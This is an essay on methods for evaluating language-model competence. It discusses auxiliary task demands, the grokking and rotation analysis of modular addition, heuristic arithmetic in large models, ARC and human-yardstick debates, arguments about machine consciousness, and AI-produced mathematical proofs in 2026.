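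Measuring word probabilities also requires access that companies may not give. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users obtain arbitrary word probabilities from one of its models. Researchers who study a closed model may have to prompt it with questions instead.

### Three extra words

A probability measurement can also mislead. In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) used sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are …", where "holds" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the correct and incorrect verb forms, so the models did not have to understand any question.

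The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, made almost no mistakes without the words "near the cabinet". With them, all the GPT-2 models did worse than chance on the inner verb when its singular noun stood between two plurals. After "the keys that the man near the cabinets", for example, they leaned towards "hold" instead of "holds". People in an earlier experiment also found such sentences difficult but did better than chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models' grasp of syntax was brittle compared with ours.

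But as Millière and Rathkopf recount, Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2023 that the human participants received instructions, training and feedback before they were scored, whereas the models were given each sentence without any preparation. When Lampinen put a few worked examples before the test sentence, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Lampinen also reanalysed the earlier human data and found that people may not have done better than chance on the difficult sentences at first.

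A sceptic could say that the examples taught the models the skill instead of revealing it. A handful of sentences is very little from which to learn how English agreement works, and copying doesn't easily explain success at greater depth. But examples can give away a pattern that happens to work for the test, such as which verb form usually comes first. Researchers could check by varying the examples. If sentences with a different structure help as much, the model is probably using them to identify the kind of text it is dealing with. If only near-copies help, the sceptic's explanation is better. Lampinen also used a much larger model than GPT-2, so the result doesn't show that examples would have helped the models that originally failed.

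### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

In the grammar tests, it is fairly clear which demands are separate from the ability being tested. Knowing that "every child have" is wrong doesn't require being able to discuss it. In analogy tests, the ability is harder to separate from the other demands, as a dispute between two groups of researchers shows.

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that a language model could match or beat the average person on several kinds of analogy problem, including puzzles with strings of letters. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave models similar puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet.

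| | Normal alphabet | Shuffled alphabet that begins K D W B R M T X |
|---|---|---|
| **Example** | A B C becomes A B E | K D W becomes K D R |
| **Question** | M N O becomes ? | B R M becomes ? |
| **Answer** | M N Q | B R X |

The last letter moves two places forward in both columns. Anyone who knows the normal alphabet can easily go from O past P to Q, but in the shuffled one the solver has to find M in the list and count past T to X. According to Millière and Rathkopf, models did worse with shuffled alphabets, and Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting, which language models did poorly unless they could write and run a short computer program.

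The two sides can disagree about whether counting is part of the ability being tested. Webb's side can say that the analogy is seeing that the last letter moves by two. A person who saw this and then miscounted would have made a counting error, and people can keep looking back at the printed alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell's side can say that general reasoning by analogy means applying a relation to unfamiliar material, and that a solver that can do this only with a sequence it has memorised lacks the general ability. On that view, the test with the normal alphabet was the misleading one, because the solver could rely partly on memory.

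Millière and Rathkopf suggest that a demand is auxiliary for a given system if the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role when it succeeds. This helps in principle, but applying it requires knowing which parts do what, and on the normal alphabet a model may be using the memorised sequence that is missing from the shuffled one. It is easier to test behaviour by asking the model which letter comes two places after M in the list, with no analogy involved, and separately asking it to state the rule in words without applying it. A model that states the rule but miscounts has the part of the ability that Webb's group cares about. If the model counts correctly and still gets the analogy wrong, counting can't explain the failure.

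Even then, the two groups could agree on every result and still disagree about what "analogy" means. That seems tolerable, as long as neither reports the score as though the definition were settled.

### Limits on computation

Later work has undermined Katzir's claim that more time is of no use to a language model. A model that must answer at once does a fixed amount of computation for each word it produces, and theoretical work has shown that many problems with a long series of steps can't be solved with that much computation. If the model first writes out intermediate steps, it can build on them, as a student does with pen and paper. Since late 2024 developers have trained "reasoning models", such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, to do this. Millière and Rathkopf cite a 2025 study in which a model scored higher on difficult mathematics and science questions when researchers let it write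 for longer before answering.

A model can do the extra computation without writing anything. One experimental model passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word. Researchers gave it a sentence, with a blank to fill, about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because something is too big. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars" for the blank, but after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks", without any retraining or change to the question.

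A model's failure is harder to interpret when it had room to work. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small towers and failed completely on large ones, which the Apple group took as a sign of basic limits in the models' reasoning.

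Critics objected that the models had to write out every move. Fifteen disks need 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 moves, and a list that long may not fit within a model's output limit. Running out of paper at move 20,000 would not show that a person failed to understand the puzzle.

The objection about the length limit is a good one for fifteen disks, but the limit cannot explain where the failures began. Accuracy had already collapsed by about ten disks, and the 1,023 moves needed for ten did fit. The Apple group also found that models wrote less reasoning once the puzzles passed a certain difficulty, although they had plenty of their allowance left.

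The scoring might explain the failure, because it required a perfect list and small error rates add up over a thousand moves. A solver who gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time will complete all 1,023 without a mistake in about 36 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per move, the chance is about 1 in 30,000. Most people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would probably slip somewhere in a thousand written moves. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the models understood the puzzle, and better evidence that they could not carry out a long procedure reliably. For many practical purposes, carrying out the procedure reliably is the more important ability.

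### Can any failure be excused?

One obvious worry is that a determined defender can always blame a model's failure on some auxiliary factor. If examples don't help, perhaps they were poor, and if more computation doesn't help, perhaps the model needed even more. No test could then show that a model lacks competence.

Anyone who blames a model's failure on a particular factor should remove that factor and see whether performance recovers. Hu and Frank did this by taking a measurement from the model instead of asking it a question, and Lampinen did it by adding examples. The length limit fails this test as an explanation for models' errors on the Tower of Hanoi, because they also made errors on towers for which the limit did not matter. Each excuse that fails in this way should make the next one less believable, just as repeated failures of the mirror test with well-chosen marks would count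 against self-recognition in a species of fish.

Some failures remain even when the comparison with humans is fair. Firestone describes a study in which researchers trained nine image-recognition networks on puzzles made of simple shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched, or whether one enclosed the other. But all nine performed at or near chance when they had to tell whether two shapes were the same or different, which people find trivial. The researchers had ruled out poor visual acuity as the cause, and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from. Firestone reasonably concludes that the difference between them was deep. The networks date from before 2020 and were of a kind that passes information only forwards, so the finding is no guide to what AI systems can do now.

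He draws a parallel with Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee raised among people. Researchers taught Nim American Sign Language because a chimpanzee's vocal tract might be unsuited to speech. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. One chimpanzee is limited evidence, but his failure is better evidence about whether chimpanzees can learn language than the silence of chimpanzees who had only heard English, because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract.

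Testers can also go too far when they remove a factor. If a model solves the shuffled-alphabet puzzles only when it can run a program, the program has done the counting, and whether the model should get credit depends on what the test was for. Clever Hans, too, did well when he could see a questioner who knew the answer. Testers have to exclude help that supplies the answer, and one way to detect it is to give the same help on questions where it should be useless.

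How much help to allow also depends on why one is testing. Hu and Frank distinguish between trying to make a model fail and trying to reveal what it knows, and they warn that underclaiming can be dangerous as well as overclaiming. The danger of underclaiming is clearest in safety evaluations, where a developer checks before release whether a model could, for instance, help someone break into a computer network. If the model fails because the testers allowed it only a short answer, the developer may release it without the safeguards it needs, and a user who lets it work for longer, or shows it a few examples, will find the ability that the test missed. In these evaluations, testers should give the model every legitimate aid that an attacker could give it. They should also report how much computation they allowed, since a failure after a minute of reasoning is weak evidence of what the same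 model can do in a day.

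## When a language model succeeds by methods unlike ours

A language model can pass a test and still get no credit because it did not do the task as a person would. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a method unlike the human one cannot be real competence, however well it works. They would instead ask whether the method is general and robust. By that standard, a program that worked out sums by a strange but reliable procedure would count as competent, but one that had stored the answers to a million sums would not, because it could not do a sum missing from its list.

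A pocket calculator also passes the test for arithmetic, and it should, because passing means only that it can add. Passing doesn't mean that the calculator understands numbers or has a mind, so its success doesn't show that the test is too easy.

### Adding by rotation

The clearest example of an unhuman method comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, in which numbers start again at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. For their main network, the limit was 113. That network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but it had only one layer and learned only from these sums.

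The network adds by turning. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 7 is 210° and 8 is 240°. Together they make 450°, a full circle plus 90°, and 90° is 3 o'clock. The network does this on several clocks at once, whose hands move at different speeds, and gives each possible answer c a score:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, p is the limit, and k is the number of full turns a clock's hand makes in counting from 0 to p. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. The right answer gives such an angle on every clock, so it gets the highest score. One slow clock would not be enough, because with k = 1 and p = 113 an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. The network relied on five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores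 about −2.

Nobody programmed this method. Nanda and colleagues worked it out from the trained network and then tested their explanation. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network's predictions clearly worse, while removing everything else improved them.

There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so a complete table of answers would also get full marks. But the network trained on 30 per cent of the questions and ended up answering nearly all the others correctly, which shows that its method is general. It is general only within a range, since the same network cannot add with a limit of 114.

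The network soon answered its training questions perfectly, but it seemed to have learned nothing general, because it did badly on new questions until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Nanda and colleagues found three phases. In the first 1,400 passes the network memorised answers. Over the next 8,000 it built the rotation method, while its results on new questions hardly changed. Then a training rule that penalises large weights removed the memorised answers, and the score on new questions rose sharply. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the general method as "heavily hampered" until then by noise from the memorised answers.

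Millière and Rathkopf count this interference as an auxiliary factor. Someone who tested the network after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it could only memorise, although much of the general method was already in place. When Nanda and colleagues scored the network on its five frequencies alone, however, the result kept improving during the last phase, so the late jump came partly from a better method and partly from less interference.

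In a later case, an orderly method looked disorderly. Researchers studying networks that multiply in clock arithmetic found that the networks used every frequency, which suggested a different and less intelligible method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this result came from analysing multiplication with a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the right tool, only a few frequencies stand out, and the network can be seen to convert multiplication into addition, as logarithms do. For example, with a limit of 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, which is 5. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5. The earlier researchers had compared the network with a method they already knew rather than with people, but the effect was much the same.

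### Arithmetic in full-sized language models

Language models that learned from ordinary text may use much less tidy methods for arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four of them, chiefly Meta's Llama3-8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =". It found individual units inside the network that responded to narrow patterns, and nothing like the column subtraction that children learn. One unit, for instance, became active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the scores of the numbers in that range. When enough of these small increases overlapped, the correct answer, 158, received the highest score.

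Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important units to a recognisable pattern. When they switched off all the units for one pattern, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. They describe the model's method as a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between an algorithm and memorised answers.

This method does worse than rotation on the test of generality, even though Llama3-8B is far more capable than the small network. Llama3-8B made mistakes on problems within the range of numbers that Nikankin and colleagues tested, which a correct algorithm would not do. The units for the relevant patterns were present in those cases too, but on average they gave slightly too little support to the right answer. These mistakes are a good reason to give the model only partial credit for arithmetic, and that reason doesn't depend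 on how people subtract.

The multiplication case is a reason for some caution. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted the units by patterns that humans can recognise, and there might be a tidier description that nobody has tried. They also point out that their models process a number such as 226 as a whole, which makes it hard to work digit by digit. Models that process single digits may use a different method.

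In 2025 Anthropic reported that its language model Claude adds along two paths at once, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out the last digit exactly. For 36 + 59, the first would lead to somewhere in the nineties and the second to a final 5. But when researchers asked Claude how it had added, it described the standard method taught in schools. Anyone who believed this description would credit the model with a human method it had not used. Deciding that Claude cannot add because its real method is different would be mechanistic chauvinism. The wrong description is evidence of a separate weakness in reporting on its own workings, which people are not very reliable at either.

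### The case for the human yardstick

Millière and Rathkopf raise the main objection to their own view. Humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and language models acquired their abilities from text that humans wrote, so it seems reasonable to measure the models against us. One could add that words such as "analogy" and "planning" got their meaning from human cases. If testers stop comparing models with humans, it is unclear what they mean when they say that a model can plan.

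In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet made a more technical case for testing intelligence on the range of tasks humans can do. No system can be good at every possible task, so an intelligence can be "general" only relative to some range, and Chollet argues for the human range because it is the one we know. Millière and Rathkopf's test has the same difficulty. The rotation method is general for a limit of 113 and useless for 114, so someone has to decide how wide the range must be, as Chollet does openly.

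Chollet's test, ARC, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to need only basic notions that people have from early childhood, such as objects and counting. Language models did badly on them for years, until OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent in December 2024 using a very large amount of computation. In 2025, Chollet and his colleagues released a harder version and previewed a third, made up of small games without instructions.

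In 2024 Chollet gave an end point for what may look like moving the goalposts. He wrote that general AI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Evidence can show whether that condition has been met. The condition is also one-sided, because it ignores tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people. Humans would fail the reverse test and so be judged to lack general intelligence. The one-sidedness does no harm in a test of whether AI covers the human range, but it becomes a bias if people treat the result as a measure of intelligence in general.

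The philosopher Tim Crane told Arnold (2026), in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, that "intelligent" is a word for evaluating thought and action, like "moral", and that no single scale could rank people, machines and animals. If he is right, a low ARC score shows that a system is bad at ARC puzzles and perhaps at similar tasks, but the system has no overall level of intelligence for the score to measure.

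Millière and Rathkopf reply that researchers can use human abilities to decide what to look for first without treating them as conditions a model must meet. Someone might start by looking for human-like memory in a model, find a mechanism that does part of the same job differently, and revise the category to fit. This approach is sensible, but if researchers can keep revising what counts as memory, they will always find some. A revised category should therefore predict something new about the model's successes and failures, or there is no reason to prefer it to the old one.

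### Does it matter what a system is made of?

They also assume that researchers can set physical make-up aside. They point out that if an ability were defined as requiring neurons, no computer could have it and no experiment would be needed to find out. That is a good reason not to settle the matter by definition, but researchers could still discover that some property depends on the material, as digestion does.

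A language model's unfamiliar method matters little for addition, because success there depends only on the answers. Consciousness is a harder case. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Seth (2026) argues that consciousness is probably tied to life. A computer can simulate a rainstorm without making anything wet, and Seth argues that a simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness were itself a kind of computation, which he doubts. He thinks that what a brain's parts do cannot be separated from what they are. Some neurons apparently fire to clear away waste from their own metabolism, so a perfect silicon replacement would need a metabolism too. Seth says that he has no conclusive argument and that his is a minority view.

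Seth's argument about simulation doesn't apply to arithmetic, because a computer that simulates adding two numbers does add them. He also says that today's AI systems are arguably already intelligent in some ways, so he treats intelligence and consciousness as separate questions.

Crane's claim is broader, because it concerns having a mind at all. In Arnold's summary, which Crane agreed with, the argument is that a thing must be an organism with a point of view to have a mind, and that a model answering hundreds of thousands of people at once has no single point of view. One could reply that we should judge a single conversation, or an agent with its own memory, rather than the underlying model. That would answer the objection about having many perspectives but would not meet the requirement to be an organism. Crane (2026), in *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?*, complains that people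 who think the right computation is enough for sentience are assuming what they need to prove. The same complaint applies to anyone who simply requires an organism. Seth does better because he offers a reason why life might matter.

Neither the philosopher nor the neuroscientist is using humans as the standard. A cleaner fish could meet their criteria, since it is an organism and may well have a point of view. Both could be right about minds and consciousness, and language models would still be competent at many things.

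Seth is more worried about the opposite error. He expects people to wrongly see consciousness in AI more often than they overlook it. His reason is that chatbots use language as we do, which may have nothing to do with consciousness, but are not alive, which may matter a great deal. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that a chatbot he was working on had feelings. Seth compares the impression that a chatbot is conscious to the optical illusion in which two equal lines still look unequal after we measure them. If he is right, explaining how chatbots work will not make the impression go away. Companies could exploit users' attachment to their products, and people might grant AI systems rights that make it harder to switch them off.

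These are serious dangers, and careless use of words such as "understands" in a report of a model's abilities can make them worse. But they come mostly from attributing feelings and a self to the model, so they are not a reason to doubt that it can add.

### Looking inside and watching behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers cannot settle questions about a model's beliefs, desires and intentions by looking inside it, though the work on modular addition might suggest they could. To look for beliefs, researchers often train a small separate program, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true or false. But a successful probe may have picked up something else, such as whether most people believe the sentence.

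Even a probe that tracked truth might not distinguish believing something from accepting it for practical purposes, as a lawyer may proceed on the assumption that a client is innocent. Friedman and Duede say that philosophers tell these apart by changing the circumstances. Belief should respond to evidence but not to a change in the stakes alone, whereas acceptance can vary with the stakes. To find out which a model has, researchers would have to observe its behavior in many situations.

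Friedman and Duede also discuss a study of how Claude writes rhyming couplets. Claude had apparently settled on "hat" as the last word of a line, but "cat" continued to influence what it wrote. The philosopher who analysed this result took it as a sign that the model wasn't committed to its plan as a person with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan while keeping a second available. The philosopher had judged the model against an ideal that human planners don't meet either, a mistake Buckner named anthropofabulation.

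Friedman and Duede do not want researchers to stop looking inside models. They repeat a point from neuroscience that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. Nanda and colleagues knew from the start that their network's task was addition, so they could tell what the rotations were for. But they could not have found the half-built method from the network's answers alone.

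### Correct proofs and missing understanding

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. On 24 November, OpenAI released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). One disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional shape. Lean, a program that checks each logical step, verified the proof. On 2 December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. Radar Digital reported that a team of AI agents had produced it with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano (*DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*, 2026).

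Lean checks a proof the same way regardless of who found it or how, so a critic has to grant the performance. Evidence could settle several remaining objections. A critic might say that the human guide did the important work, and a record of the collaboration would help to check this. Or the published successes might be a few lucky results among many failures, in which case the system should do badly on new problems that someone else selects in advance.

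A critic may also grant that the proofs are correct but say that the system doesn't understand them. Gilestro reports the same response to an earlier program that solved geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He proposes a "concession test", in which critics say in advance what a system would have to do to change their minds. They must name a test that somebody could run and that would count equally in favour of a human or an animal that passed, and they may not add conditions afterwards.

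Gilestro lists seven warning signs that someone who denies a system is intelligent has stopped responding to evidence. Any one of three is enough: no result could count against the denial, it rests on a missing essence that nobody can observe, or it follows simply from what kind of thing the system is. The other four are double standards, shifting criteria, objecting to the method instead of the result, and treating training as cheating. Each of these four can be fair in a particular case, such as objecting to the method when it is a table of stored answers, and Gilestro is suspicious only when critics use them wholesale. Gilestro leaves consciousness aside. The signs also apply only to denials, although people who credit models with understanding should have to say what would change their minds as well.

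Someone who doubts that an AI system understands its proof could meet Gilestro's demand quite easily. Mathematicians who understand a proof can usually say which assumption it depends on and what goes wrong without it. They can adapt the argument to a related problem, and they have a good chance of finding the error in a plausible false version. A critic can ask an AI system to do the same things. If it fails, the critic has found a real gap in its mathematical competence, even though the proof is correct. If it passes and the critic still says it lacks understanding, the disagreement is no longer about mathematics. It may be about consciousness. Seth's arguments are relevant to that question, but they give no reason to expect the system to do worse on the next problem.
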